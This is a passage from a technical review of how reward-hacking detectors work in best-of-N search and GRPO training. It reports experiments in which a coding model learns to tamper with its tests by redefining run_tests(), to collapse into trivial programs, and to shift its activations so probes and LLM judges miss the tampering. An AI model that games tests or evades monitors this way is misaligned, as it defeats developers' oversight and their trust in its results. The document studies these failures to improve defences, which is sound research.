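| 10 | 71% | 91% |
| 100 | 68% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 14% | 52% |

Without a filter, compliance peaks between 10 and 20 candidates, far fewer than n*. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale for the crossover, not as the best number of candidates to draw.

The filter helps in every row. At any given reward, passing the filter multiplies the odds that a candidate is compliant by 4.5. But within each group, the filter removes the same fraction of candidates at every reward level. The shape of each tail therefore stays the same, and with enough candidates, the top one comes from the same group as it would without the filter. A random pick has at most an 82% chance of being compliant. Choosing by reward does better than that with 100 candidates and worse with 10,000.

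This example favors the filter because compliant outputs have the higher average reward. The tampered programs in earlier sections, by contrast, earn more than honest failures. When violations have both a higher mean reward and a wider spread, each candidate after the first makes it more likely that the selected output is a violation.

Some evidence suggests that real rewards behave like this. Yano and colleagues took 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a model with a mathematics or coding problem, and scored them with six reward models (models trained to rate answers). Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often had higher variance. In some settings, accuracy rose at first as candidates were added, then fell. These experiments had no separate detector, and the violations were wrong answers, so the results support the comparison of tails but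 not the filter column above.

### How little a random detector takes off the best violation

A filter that removes most violations can still leave some with high rewards. Suppose there are 10,000 violations with Gaussian rewards, and the detector catches a random 90% of them. To leading order, the best reward among the violations falls from √(2 ln 10,000) ≈ 4.29 standard deviations above the mean to √(2 ln 1,000) ≈ 3.72, a drop of only about 0.57 standard deviations.

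The leading-order formula overstates the maximum. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a closer approximation, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which puts the drop at 0.61.

| Detection rate | Violations left | Best reward, leading order | Best reward, closer formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.86 |
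| 90% | 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 |
| 99% | 100 | 3.03 | 2.50 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 2.15 | 1.54 |

Even if the detector misses only one violation in a thousand, the best violation it misses is still about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The filter also lowers the best reward by less as the search grows. With a pool of a million violations, the same 90% detection rate lowers it by about 0.46 to leading order.

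Whether 0.57 standard deviations is enough depends on how far ahead the violations are. In the previous table, the best compliant candidate and the best violation were close for most values of N, so a modest handicap changed many outcomes. If the best violation leads by two standard deviations, it will still nearly always win.

The same calculation suggests how a flat penalty compares with a filter. A penalty keeps the 9,000 flagged violations as candidates but lowers their reward. Before the penalty, the best of them is about 0.55 standard deviations ahead of the best missed one, so a much smaller penalty does little because the best flagged violation usually still ranks higher. With a penalty of 0.6, the top-ranked violation is a flagged one about half the time. This falls to about one time in six at 1.0 and about one in fifty at 1.5, where the penalty acts almost like a filter.

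In the two-option example, the filter beat even an enormous penalty because the detector sometimes flagged both options. With ten candidates, half of them compliant, the detector flags all of them only 0.03% of the time. So in a large search, it matters very little whether you use a filter or a sufficiently large penalty.

### Adding detectors, or asking the same one again

Since one detector with random errors helps so little, an obvious remedy is to use several. If the system used three independent detectors, each with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, and rejected any candidate that at least one of them flagged, it would miss only 0.8% of violations. False alarms would rise to 27%, but when half the candidates comply, the precision ceiling would go from 82% to 99%.

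Real detectors' errors are far from independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to pick the better of two responses and compared their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a general benchmark, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was ρ = 0.56. By a standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), those three judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. On a dataset of safety preferences, a majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time, below their individual average of 71%.

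*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found much the same on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent votes would have reached about 94%, and better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap.

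*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) explains why stacking such checks helps less than expected. The wrong answers that pass the first few checks are mostly ones that such checks tend to miss, so they are harder for later checks to catch. In the paper's worked example, half the answers are right, each check misses 30% of wrong ones on average, and verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

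| Checks passed | Share correct if checks were independent | Share correct with correlated checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

If some fraction of violations passes every check, there is again a ceiling on the share of surviving candidates that comply. If 5% of violations always pass and half the candidates are compliant, adding checks cannot raise that share above about 95%. These figures assume no false alarms. Han shows that when checks also reject good answers, adding more can eventually lower the share, even if a single check raises it. This happens when good answers that nearly always pass are rarer than bad answers that nearly always pass. His evidence is mathematical and synthetic, so it shows that correlation can have this effect but doesn't establish how often it does.

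*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* measures a different way of using extra checks, a majority vote among repeated calls to randomly chosen judges. Voting lowers the ceiling exactly when it multiplies the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, going from one call to nine multiplied acceptance of wrong answers by 1.052 and of right ones by 1.026. The ceiling fell on 61% of problems, although overall success hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers there were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and when most judges share a mistake, voting makes that mistake more likely. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success with 64 candidates by 4.8 percentage points.

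Han recommends checks that differ in model family, modality or source of evidence. Changing only the provider doesn't seem to be enough. Hossain and colleagues report an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 when they paired a frontier judge with a small open-weight one. Adding five such small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small judges also made more mistakes, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strongest judges (91.5% against 93.3%). A different kind of check, such as running the code or comparing files before and after, seems more promising than adding another similar model as a judge.

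### Drawing fewer candidates

The other way to limit exploitation is to search less. Whether this helps depends on how harmful a violation is. Let a compliant output be worth 1, an empty result 0, and a violation −c. In the first table of this section, each extra draw adds compliant outputs and violations in the ratio 4.5 to 1. The system should therefore keep drawing until something passes if c is below 4.5, and should not draw at all if c is above 4.5.

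In practice there is usually a finite best number of attempts in between, because tasks differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues sampled 200 programs for each HumanEval task and tried several values of c. At c = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even when computation was treated as free. Across all their tests, the best limit was often below ten. Most easy tasks produce a passing program early, so the tasks still running after many attempts are mainly hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

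Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 10% of candidates being violations, and half are hard, with 98% being violations, and the detector has t = 0.8 and f = 0.1 on both. Among outputs that pass on the first draw, 21% are violations. Among those that pass only after five rejections, 91% are. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) had human experts recheck accepted answers to mathematics problems and found that the share of false acceptances grew with the number of attempts a problem had needed. LLM judges underestimated that share. A long run of rejections is therefore a reason to distrust whatever passes next, and a system that gives up after a few flagged candidates avoids the outputs most likely to be violations.

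A system that picks at random among unflagged candidates loses nothing by stopping at the first one that passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that, in simulations on competitive programming tasks, stopping early matched the success of a fixed plan while using 5% to 25% less of the budget.

Stopping early gives up some reward, so a system that picks by reward needs a rule for when to stop. Yano and colleagues fit two Gaussian distributions to the rewards seen so far, without using labels, and assume that the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers. After at least 32 candidates, the system stops if the lower-mean distribution has the wider spread and the number of candidates has passed the estimated n*. With the reward model most prone to the problem, this rule improved accuracy on the datasets where long searches did harm, and it reduced the number of candidates drawn.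 It did not improve accuracy where more candidates kept helping.

The rule would need changing before anyone used it against deliberate rule-breaking, because it treats the higher-scoring group as the correct one. If cheating scores higher on average than honest work, the rule treats the violations as correct answers and could let the search continue when it should stop.

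## What a penalty and a filter teach a model during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning updates the model based on its answers, unlike a search over candidates, so each missed violation can make similar ones more likely. GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's mean and discourages those below it. A penalty changes the scores in that mean, while a filter removes flagged answers from the group before the algorithm computes it.

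### One update with four answers

Suppose the model writes four programs for a LeetCode problem, and we score them with the rewards Wong and colleagues use. One solves the problem honestly and earns 3.5. Another is an honest attempt that fails but earns 0.5 for compiling. The other two redefine run_tests() and earn 3.5 each, but the detector flags only one. The table gives each program's advantage, which is its reward minus the group mean, not divided by the standard deviation.

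| | No detector | Screening | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 2.75 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Honest success | +0.75 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Honest failure | −2.25 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| Flagged violation | +0.75 | none | −1.5 |
| Missed violation | +0.75 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| **Net push towards violating** | **+1.5** | **+1.0** | **0** |
| **Contrast, missed minus flagged** | **0** | **1.0** | **3.0** |

The net push is the sum of the two violations' advantages. It measures how the update affects features the violations share. For example, both programs contain a line that redefines run_tests(), so the update applies both advantages to that line. The contrast is the difference between the two advantages, and it measures how the update treats features that distinguish the programs. If only the missed program has a reassuring comment above the tampering line, the contrast measures how strongly the update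 favours adding such comments, and so how strongly it teaches the model to evade the detector.

The penalty discourages violation more than screening does, but it also teaches evasion more. Changing the penalty's size doesn't remove this trade-off, because each extra point in this group lowers the net push by 0.5 and raises the contrast by 1. A penalty of 1.5 gives a net push of +0.75 and a contrast of 1.5, while a penalty of 6 gives a net push of −1.5 and a contrast of 6.

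The zero in the last column follows from the deterring-penalty formula. The violations earn 1.5 more than the average honest program, and the detector catches half of them without raising false alarms, so the deterring penalty is 1.5/0.5 = 3.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a general version of the net push. They consider any fixed property of an output, such as whether it contains a certain kind of comment, and show that one update changes the property's average level by

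change in the trait = Cov(ω, s).

Here s is the output's score for the trait, and ω is the factor by which the update multiplies that output's probability. This is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average from one generation to the next. If each answer's probability changes in proportion to its advantage, the covariance for the trait "redefines run_tests()" is proportional to the net push in the table.

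Reinforcement learning can change a trait that the reward doesn't measure. Soubki and colleagues used GRPO to train a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with prompts that included an answer suggested by another person. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The covariances, summed over training, closely matched the measured change. A comment style that happens to accompany missed violations can spread in the same way.

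### Screening is a penalty that changes size

Leaving an answer out of both the mean and the update has the same effect as giving it a reward equal to the mean of the other answers, because that reward leaves the mean unchanged and gives the answer an advantage of zero. In the four-program group, the other three programs average 2.5, so screening out the flagged violation has the same effect as penalizing it by 1.

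This implied penalty depends on the other programs in the group. The next table shows three groups of 16 programs on a problem that the model cannot solve honestly, so every honest program earns 0.5.

| Flagged violations | Missed violations | Honest failures | Screening: missed / flagged | Penalty of 3: missed / flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14 | +2.80 / none | +2.81 / −0.19 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | +2.00 / none | +2.25 / −0.75 |
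| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 / none | +1.50 / −1.50 |

The two designs teach almost the same thing while violations are rare, and differ most once violations are dominant. Every unflagged answer then earns 3.5, so the filter no longer favours missed violations over flagged ones, whereas the penalty still favours them by 3 points. This may help explain why, under probe penalties, Wong and colleagues saw representation evasion develop only after tampering became dominant.

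A filter that discards flagged answers still trains the model toward violations if they earn more than the average unflagged answer. Each missed violation then has a positive advantage, and the flagged ones contribute nothing to offset it. Better detection weakens this effect but can't reverse it, and some of it remains at any detection rate below 100%. A large enough penalty on flagged answers can reverse it.

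A penalty of 3 isn't always large enough. In the first row of the table, the flagged violation has an advantage of −0.19, the same as each honest failure, because the penalty only cancels the reward the violation gained. On a problem the model can't solve, tampering therefore scores the same as an honest failure when the detector catches it and 3 points more when it doesn't.

Let s now be the share of honest attempts that succeed. With a penalty equal to the 3-point reward for correctness, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 3f on average and a violation earns 3.5 − 3t. Honesty earns more only if

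s > 1 − (t − f).

With a detector at t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, honest attempts must succeed more than 20% of the time to earn more than violations on average. Wong and colleagues make the same comparison at a success rate of about 35%, where a violation earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. With their coding probe at its middle threshold, honest attempts would have to succeed 59% of the time, but the untrained model solved only about 20% of the training problems. Doubling the penalty to 6 lowers the 59% requirement to 17%, but also doubles the contrast.

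Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, give some direct evidence that honest success matters this much. In a coding environment with the same rewards and no detector, they limited how many correct programs could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner two small models began tampering with tests.

### How developers implement the two designs

When Wong and colleagues screen out a flagged answer, its reward affects neither the mean nor the standard deviation of its group. The code also sets to zero the answer's policy-gradient loss, the part of the training objective that makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage. But it keeps the KL loss on the answer's tokens so that the total stays comparable with runs without screening. Through this loss, flagged answers can still make tampering less likely if it has become more common than in the reference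 model, but the effect is slight because the coefficient in these runs was only 0.001.

The flat penalty is simpler to implement because the code lowers the flagged rewards and then computes the advantages as usual. Wong and colleagues set the penalty to 3.0 by default in the coding environment and also tried 1.5 and 6.0. A developer can also train on flagged answers but keep them from affecting the final model, as Ward and colleagues do, by confining the updates from those answers to parameters that are later removed.

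Wu and Tang use a graded version of the penalty. They compute a "shortcut" score from the model's activations, standardise it within the group, and subtract a penalty only from answers with above-average scores. A two-sided adjustment would also give a bonus to low-scoring answers, which could teach the model to suppress the score. Their one-sided rule removes this explicit bonus but leaves an indirect one, because lowering some rewards also lowers the group mean and so raises every other answer's advantage. In the four-program example, the missed violation's advantage rose from +0.75 to +1.5 although its reward hadn't changed.

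### Answers that resemble violations

Many detectors flag only completed violations. Wong and colleagues counted a program as reward hacking if it passed its own replacement tests but failed the real ones. If a program redefined run_tests() but also solved the problem, they counted it as correct with attempted reward hacking.

If one of these near-violations replaces the missed violation in the four-program group, it earns 3.5 and the detector correctly doesn't flag it, so all the advantages stay the same. Under screening, the line that redefines run_tests() gets +1.0 from the near-violation and nothing from the flagged program. Under the penalty, the line gets +1.5 from the near-violation and −1.5 from the flagged program. Screening therefore reinforces the tampering line even though the detector has made no mistake, which is how tampering could take over some runs that used perfect labels.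 The remedy is to flag attempts as well as successful violations.

The penalty has this advantage because its effects spread from flagged answers to similar ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, provide a way to work out when that happens. They divide answers into correct ones, wrong ones that the verifier accepts, and rejected ones. For each kind there is a direction in which changing the model's parameters most increases that kind's probability. Call these directions g for correct answers, h for accepted errors and n for rejected answers. If q is the share of accepted answers that are errors, that share grows when

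(h − g)·(g − n) + q|h − g|² > 0.

The first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive if moving the model away from rejected answers and towards correct ones also moves it from correct answers towards accepted errors. The second term is never negative and grows with q, because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to how common they are.

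Their model assumes that the verifier gives a reward of 1 or 0 and never rejects a correct answer. The penalty of 3 in the four-program example fits these assumptions well, since the honest success and the missed violation both earn 3.5 and everything else earns 0.5. Suppose most rejected answers are flagged violations, and any change to the trained model's parameters affects flagged and missed violations almost alike. Then n is close to h, and the left-hand side is roughly −(1 − q)|h − g|², which is negative, so penalizing the violations the detector catches also makes the missed ones less common.

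If the missed violations are of a distinct kind, as with a blind spot, n is no longer close to h and the penalty provides less protection. Under screening, flagged violations don't enter the reward update, so they can't provide this protection even when the missed violations resemble them.

### What false alarms do to an update

Now take four honest programs, two of which solve the problem. The detector wrongly flags one of the successes.

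| | No detector | Screening | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged success | +1.5 | +2.0 | +2.25 |
| Wrongly flagged success | +1.5 | none | −0.75 |
| Each failure | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.75 |

When the detector flags an honest, successful program by mistake, a filter discards it, so the model learns nothing from that success. A penalty instead treats the program as a failure, which makes all of it less likely, including the correct algorithm. If the false alarms are random, they affect all kinds of honest programs equally and mostly slow learning. If the detector tends to flag something harmless, such as long comments, the penalty teaches the model to avoid it.

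A model can learn to evade a detector from false alarms alone. In one run by Wong and colleagues, the model never tampered with the tests, but a probe with a low threshold flagged about 60% of its answers early on. By the end, the probe flagged almost none. The model's activations had shifted, and the probe's detection rate on a separate set of tampered programs had fallen from 89% to 48%.

Screening has its own drawback, because the model learns from a group only if the remaining answers have different rewards. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly one time in twenty and never cheats. Then 44% of groups of 16 answers contain no success. If the detector also screens out 39.7% of honest programs at random, which is the probe's rate at its lowest threshold, 61% of groups have no success left. Wong and colleagues note that heavy screening effectively shrinks the batch in this way.

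Heavy screening can also make each missed violation more influential. In a group with 14 violations and two honest failures, each violation has an advantage of 0.375 without a detector, because nearly everything earns 3.5. If the detector removes 13 of the violations, the remaining one has an advantage of 2.0. The total push towards violating still falls, from 5.25 to 2.0, but all of it now reinforces the one missed violation.

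False alarms under a penalty can make useless answers more common. Suppose three honest programs fail and the detector wrongly flags all of them, so each receives 0.5 for compiling minus a penalty of 3, or −2.5. The fourth program returns its input unchanged. It compiles and isn't flagged, so it earns 0.5. Its advantage is +2.25, while each honest attempt has −0.75. With a penalty of 6, the useless program would also score higher than a wrongly flagged correct solution. Wong and colleagues found programs like this in runs that had collapsed, mostly under heavy graded penalties. A filter would remove the three flagged programs, leaving the useless one alone in its group with an advantage of zero.

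False alarms are not necessarily worse than misses, however. In code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi compare at a Youden's index of 0.3, training reached a score of 16.0 when most verifier errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were misses. Without errors, it reached 20.8. The verifier determined the main reward, with no separate penalty, so this is only indirect evidence about penalties.

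### Which results depend on the training algorithm

Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the original four-program group, this changes the net push to 0.71 under screening and leaves it at zero under the penalty. The contrast becomes 0.71 under screening and 2.0 under the penalty, so the two designs rank as they did before. Rad and colleagues show that, for a verifier with random errors, the average advantage of a good answer over a bad one is Youden's index divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

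This division makes the effect of a penalty harder to predict from its size. If 16 honest programs all succeed and the detector wrongly flags one, the flagged program has an advantage of about −3.9 whether the penalty is 0.1 or 6, because the penalty is the only difference between the rewards and the division cancels its size. Screening out the flagged program leaves 15 equal rewards, so there is no update. In the four-program group, a larger penalty also weakens the training signal from the task, reducing the scaled gap between an honest success and an honest failure from 2.3 without a detector to 2.0 with a penalty of 3 and 1.2 with a penalty of 6.

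The same scaling affects attempts to correct for known error rates. Gupta and Joshi explain that developers must apply such corrections after normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them. Wu and Tang apply their penalty before normalisation, so that the group statistics reflect the penalised rewards. The two recommendations are compatible because normalisation cancels a correction that shifts and rescales all rewards together, but not a penalty on only some answers.

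The group baseline matters more for screening than for the penalty. Under a penalty of 3, the unscaled contrast is always 3, because any baseline that both answers share cancels out. With a fixed baseline of 2.75, the missed violation would have an advantage of +0.75 and the flagged one −2.25, rather than +1.5 and −1.5. Over many samples, shifting every answer's advantage by the same constant has no average effect, because probabilities must add up to 1.

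This cancellation fails under screening because the update leaves out the flagged answers. If the developer kept the flagged reward in the mean, the contrast in the four-program group would fall from 1.0 to 0.75. With no baseline, it would be 3.5, which is larger than under the penalty. Screening therefore teaches evasion less strongly than the penalty only when the baseline is reasonably close to the rewards for unflagged answers.

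The harm to innocent features arises because every token in a program gets the same advantage. If the detector could flag individual lines, a developer could penalise only those lines, and a mistaken flag would leave the rest of the program unpenalised. The model could still learn to rewrite rule-breaking lines so that the detector misses them.

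## Reinforcement learning experiments that compare penalties with screening

The arithmetic of a single update suggests that a penalty discourages violations more than screening does, but also teaches the model more about evading the detector. Wong and colleagues have compared the two designs twice, in a short study from December 2025 and in a longer paper from November 2026, which is the source of most of the earlier coding examples. The second study used more runs and less specialised detectors, and its results are much less encouraging.

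### Three seeds and 200 steps

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) introduced the LeetCode task in which the model can replace run_tests(). The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard problems for 200 steps of GRPO, and ran each setting with three random seeds. Before training, the model tampered or tried to tamper in 0.09% of its answers. With no detector, tampering became the dominant behavior after 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models tampered in 79% of their answers to test problems. In another 14%, they solved the problem but still replaced the tests.

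The team tested each design with five detectors. One used perfect labels from running the real tests. Two used the same labels with some flipped at random, which lowered accuracy to 90% for one and 70% for the other. The other two were an activation probe and an LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The penalty was 3 points, the same as the reward for a correct solution.

Penalties suppressed tampering better than screening did. With perfect labels, the final tampering rate was about zero under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. With the probe, no penalty run produced more than three tampered answers during training, but tampering came to dominate one of the three screening runs. With the judge, it came to dominate two of the three screening runs. Across all five detectors, the final tampering rate exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

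That count agrees with the prediction from the update arithmetic, but it is weak evidence by itself. Each design had 15 runs (three seeds for each of five detectors), and a split at least as uneven as four to one would arise by chance about a third of the time.

At equal detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more of the test problems than models trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). The researchers suspect that penalties from false alarms discourage harmless parts of legitimate programs. With perfect labels, models trained with either method coded better than models trained without the loophole. The researchers had not expected this and could not fully explain it.

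Two failed runs show how each design can break down. In a screening run, the probe flagged more and more answers until screening removed over half of each batch. Most of the remaining answers were then tampered ones that the probe had missed, and training reinforced them. In a penalty run with the 90% detector, tampering reached about a fifth of all answers by step 100. Tampered answers earned 0.8 on average after penalties, while honest failures usually earned 0.5, so training favoured tampering on problems the model couldn't solve. *Steering RL Training* calculates that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average for tampering to −0.10, but notes that it would also have punished false alarms more heavily.

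### Random errors against real detectors

The 2026 paper kept the model and the coding task, doubled the training to 400 steps and ran every setting with ten seeds. It counted a run as a failure if tampered answers outnumbered correct ones, or if the model's rate of correct answers fell below half of what it was before training. With no detector, all ten coding runs failed.

Its main detectors were the deception-trained probe and a judge, Qwen3 235B, that received only a general description of reward hacking. Under a flat penalty of 3, most runs with either detector still ended in tampering. The models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer.

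Wong and colleagues then simulated detectors with random errors at 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy. The 90% and 70% versions suppressed tampering and preserved what the model learned about coding at least as well as the real detectors did. The 70% version did so despite being less accurate than either real detector had been before training (86% for the judge and 76% for the probe).

Accuracy is a slightly misleading basis for comparing these detectors because it depends on how many violations the test set contains. Youden's index is 0.40 for the 70% random detector and 0.41 for the probe, so it is unsurprising that the random detector could match the probe. The judge did no better than the 70% detector despite an index of 0.64, which is stronger evidence that whether errors are systematic matters more than their average rate.

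The same pattern appears with another pair of judges, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1. Before training, both caught 67% of tampered answers, with false-alarm rates of 3.5% and 4.2%, respectively. But models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B, and GLM 5.1 lost less of its accuracy during training. Letting the judges reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B and harmed GLM 5.1.

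### What tampering and honest work should earn

To explain the results with random errors, the paper relies on the average rewards mentioned earlier, which are 0.8 for tampering and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Both assume a 90% detector. Tampering then earns 3.5 one time in ten and 0.5 otherwise. At the 35% success rate that the models had reached when tampering began to spread, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 before penalties, and false alarms on a tenth of attempts take off 0.3. (The paper describes these false alarms as falling on correct attempts, but its figure of 1.25 requires them to fall on failed ones too.)

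The table extends the calculation to other detectors, using the error rates measured before training for the real ones. The last column gives the success rate at which honest work earns as much reward as tampering.

| Detector | Tampering earns | Honest attempt earns | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 0.80 | 1.25 | 20% |
| Random errors, 82.5% accurate | 1.03 | 1.03 | 35% |
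| Random errors, 70% accurate | 1.40 | 0.65 | 60% |
| Judge, Qwen3 235B | 1.48 | 1.45 | 36% |
| Probe, middle threshold | 1.97 | 1.26 | 59% |

At a penalty of 3, the break-even accuracy is about 82%. Below that, tampering earns more reward than honest work, even if the model never learns to evade the detector. This explains much of the real detectors' failure. The probe starts well below break-even. The judge starts almost exactly at break-even, so even a small loss of detection makes tampering the better choice.

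The results match these predictions only loosely. In the 2026 paper, more accurate random detectors led to less tampering and better coding, as predicted. In the December 2025 experiments, however, the only penalty run in which tampering became common used the 90% detector, where honest work should have earned more reward. None of the three penalty runs with the 70% detector ended above 20% tampering, although tampering should have earned more than twice as much reward as honest work.

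GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so the success rate on each problem matters, not just the average over all problems. With a 90% detector, tampering still raises the expected reward on every problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time. The average success rate before training was only about 20%, so there were probably many such problems. This can help explain how tampering started with the 90% detector, but not why it failed to spread with the 70% detector. The three runs of 200 steps at 70% may have been too few or too short to show it spreading.

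According to the same calculation, easier problems should reduce tampering, and they did. The experiments included two more training sets of the same size, on which the untrained model solved 38% and 49% of problems. On the easiest set, 60% of runs without a detector ended in tampering, compared with all of them on the hardest, and tampering took hold about 70 steps later. Extending the easy runs to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the lower rate was not simply a result of stopping too early. It is not surprising that most of these runs still ended in tampering, because without a detector, tampering always earns at least as much as an honest attempt. Easier problems can only narrow its advantage.

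### How much of the reward the detector controls

A detector can't discourage much if it rarely changes a reward, but if it changes most rewards, the model may mainly learn to satisfy it. Wong and colleagues measure the detector's influence with "monitor reward dominance", the average size of the penalty divided by the reward for compiling and correctness, taken over the first 20 steps.

Almost no answers contain tampering that early, so nearly every flag is a false alarm. For a flat penalty, the measure is therefore roughly the false-alarm rate times the penalty, divided by the average reward. With a penalty of 3 and a success rate of 20%, it is about 0.1 for the judge and about 0.02, 0.26 and 1.1 for the probe's three thresholds. At the last threshold, the average penalty is slightly larger than the average reward, even though there are almost no violations to catch.

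The researchers varied three aspects of the design:

- They compared screening, a flat penalty and a graded penalty.
- They set the penalty's weight to 0.5, 1 or 2 times the correctness reward.
- They raised or lowered the detector's threshold.

Higher dominance was associated with fewer failed runs (correlation −0.65). Half-weight penalties and strict thresholds did nothing to stop tampering. Models in those runs did not need to evade the detector, because tampering produced high reward despite the occasional penalty. Both studies found that screening, which gives the model the least information about the detector, allowed more failures than penalties did.

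Lowering the threshold raises both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate, and only the higher detection rate has an obvious reason to help. The correlation therefore doesn't show that false alarms are useful in themselves.

Still, lower thresholds worked better than the average rewards would predict. With the probe at its loosest threshold and a 35% success rate, the average reward would be 0.86 for tampering and only 0.36 for an honest attempt. A calculation for a single update fits the results better. If the model can't solve a problem and one answer in a group of 16 is tampered, that answer has an average advantage of about 3.3 at the strictest threshold, 1.6 at the middle one and 1.0 at the loosest, after division by the group's standard deviation, as in these runs. The advantage shrinks because the probe catches more of the early violations at looser thresholds and its false alarms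 spread out the other rewards. A loose threshold can therefore slow the spread of tampering even when honest work doesn't get the higher average reward.

### Representation drift and lost accuracy

Models learned to evade both kinds of detector. For probes, Wong and colleagues measure how training changed the model's activations by running the same answer through the trained and original models and comparing the probe's scores. The difference, which they call representation drift, is negative when the trained model's activations get a lower violation score. Under the flat penalty, drift averaged −0.24, on probe scores that run from 0 to 1. A shift of that size would move an answer from 0.6 to 0.36, below the threshold of 0.48.

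The model receives only a numerical reward and has no direct access to the probe. Earlier work had found this kind of evasion when the training objective included the probe more directly, but here an ordinary penalty was enough to cause it. The drift was concentrated around layer 22, which the probe monitored. It was smaller at layer 18 and absent at layer 9, and probes at two later layers gave slightly higher scores than before.

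Drift may mean that the model has learned to fool this particular probe. Alternatively, a model that has come to tamper routinely might represent tampering as a normal part of the task, which a probe for signs of deception could miss. In both cases, the developer no longer has a working detector.

More dominant penalties were associated with more drift, but the correlation was only −0.24. The evidence that strong penalties suppress tampering is therefore considerably better than the evidence that they cause evasion. The clearest result on evasion is that screening with probes produced no drift. This fits the group arithmetic, in which screening stops favouring missed violations over flagged ones once tampering dominates.

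Even with screening, some runs that used probes ended in tampering, because the model moved towards violations that the probe had missed from the start. Screening had no benefit with judges.

Judges also became much less accurate as training went on. In the first three runs against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same answers, the accuracy of three judges that had played no part in the training fell by 30% to 34%, so a second judge kept in reserve to check the first would have missed many of the same violations. In December 2025, detectors lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy during runs that ended in tampering, while their accuracy changed little during the others. The researchers had too few runs to say whether evasion was the cause.

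### Screening with perfect labels

In the 2026 paper, tampering took over in four of the ten runs with perfect labels, even though screening removes every violation before the model can learn from it when the detector makes no mistakes.

The cause was the kind of near-violation described earlier, a program that replaces the tests without counting as a full hack. Some of these programs also solved the problem, and others failed even their own tests. In one run that the paper describes in detail, near-violations came to make up most of the unscreened answers, while screening continued to remove every full hack.

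The earlier study had already shown signs of this, because the runs behind its 0.9% tampering rate under perfect screening had growing numbers of attempts and a slow rise in full hacks. If the true failure rate were 40%, three runs would all avoid failure about a fifth of the time, so the two results are compatible. The later runs also lasted twice as long, which gave them more time to fail. In December 2025, runs that used penalties with perfect labels showed few or no such increases, as expected from the update arithmetic.

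In the later environments, the team lowered the detector's threshold instead of flagging attempts directly, so that screening would also remove many near-violations and many honest answers.

### Runs that stopped solving problems

The heaviest graded penalty, with a maximum of 6 points (twice the correctness reward), led to a different kind of failure. In 40% of runs, the models stopped attempting the problems and produced answers that the detector scored close to zero. Most of these answers were short valid programs that just returned their input, though some models produced blank lines or garbled text instead.

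A program that returns its input and has a detector score of 0.03 gets a reward of 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. An honest program that fails with a score of 0.3 gets 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3. Even a correct solution gets less than the program that returns its input if its detector score is above 0.53. A graded penalty lowers the reward for nearly every answer, and the researchers found that at this weight the average deduction was close to the whole reward for solving the problem. The reward then depended mainly on getting a low detector score.

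Degeneration occurred in only 12 of the 670 training runs behind the paper, and two of those involved rewards for partly correct programs, not the detector. In the runs that collapsed under probes, drift averaged −0.62, more than twice its usual size. Wong and colleagues therefore classify collapse as a form of evasion and count it as a failure of the design, although these runs would have looked like successes on a measure of tampering alone.

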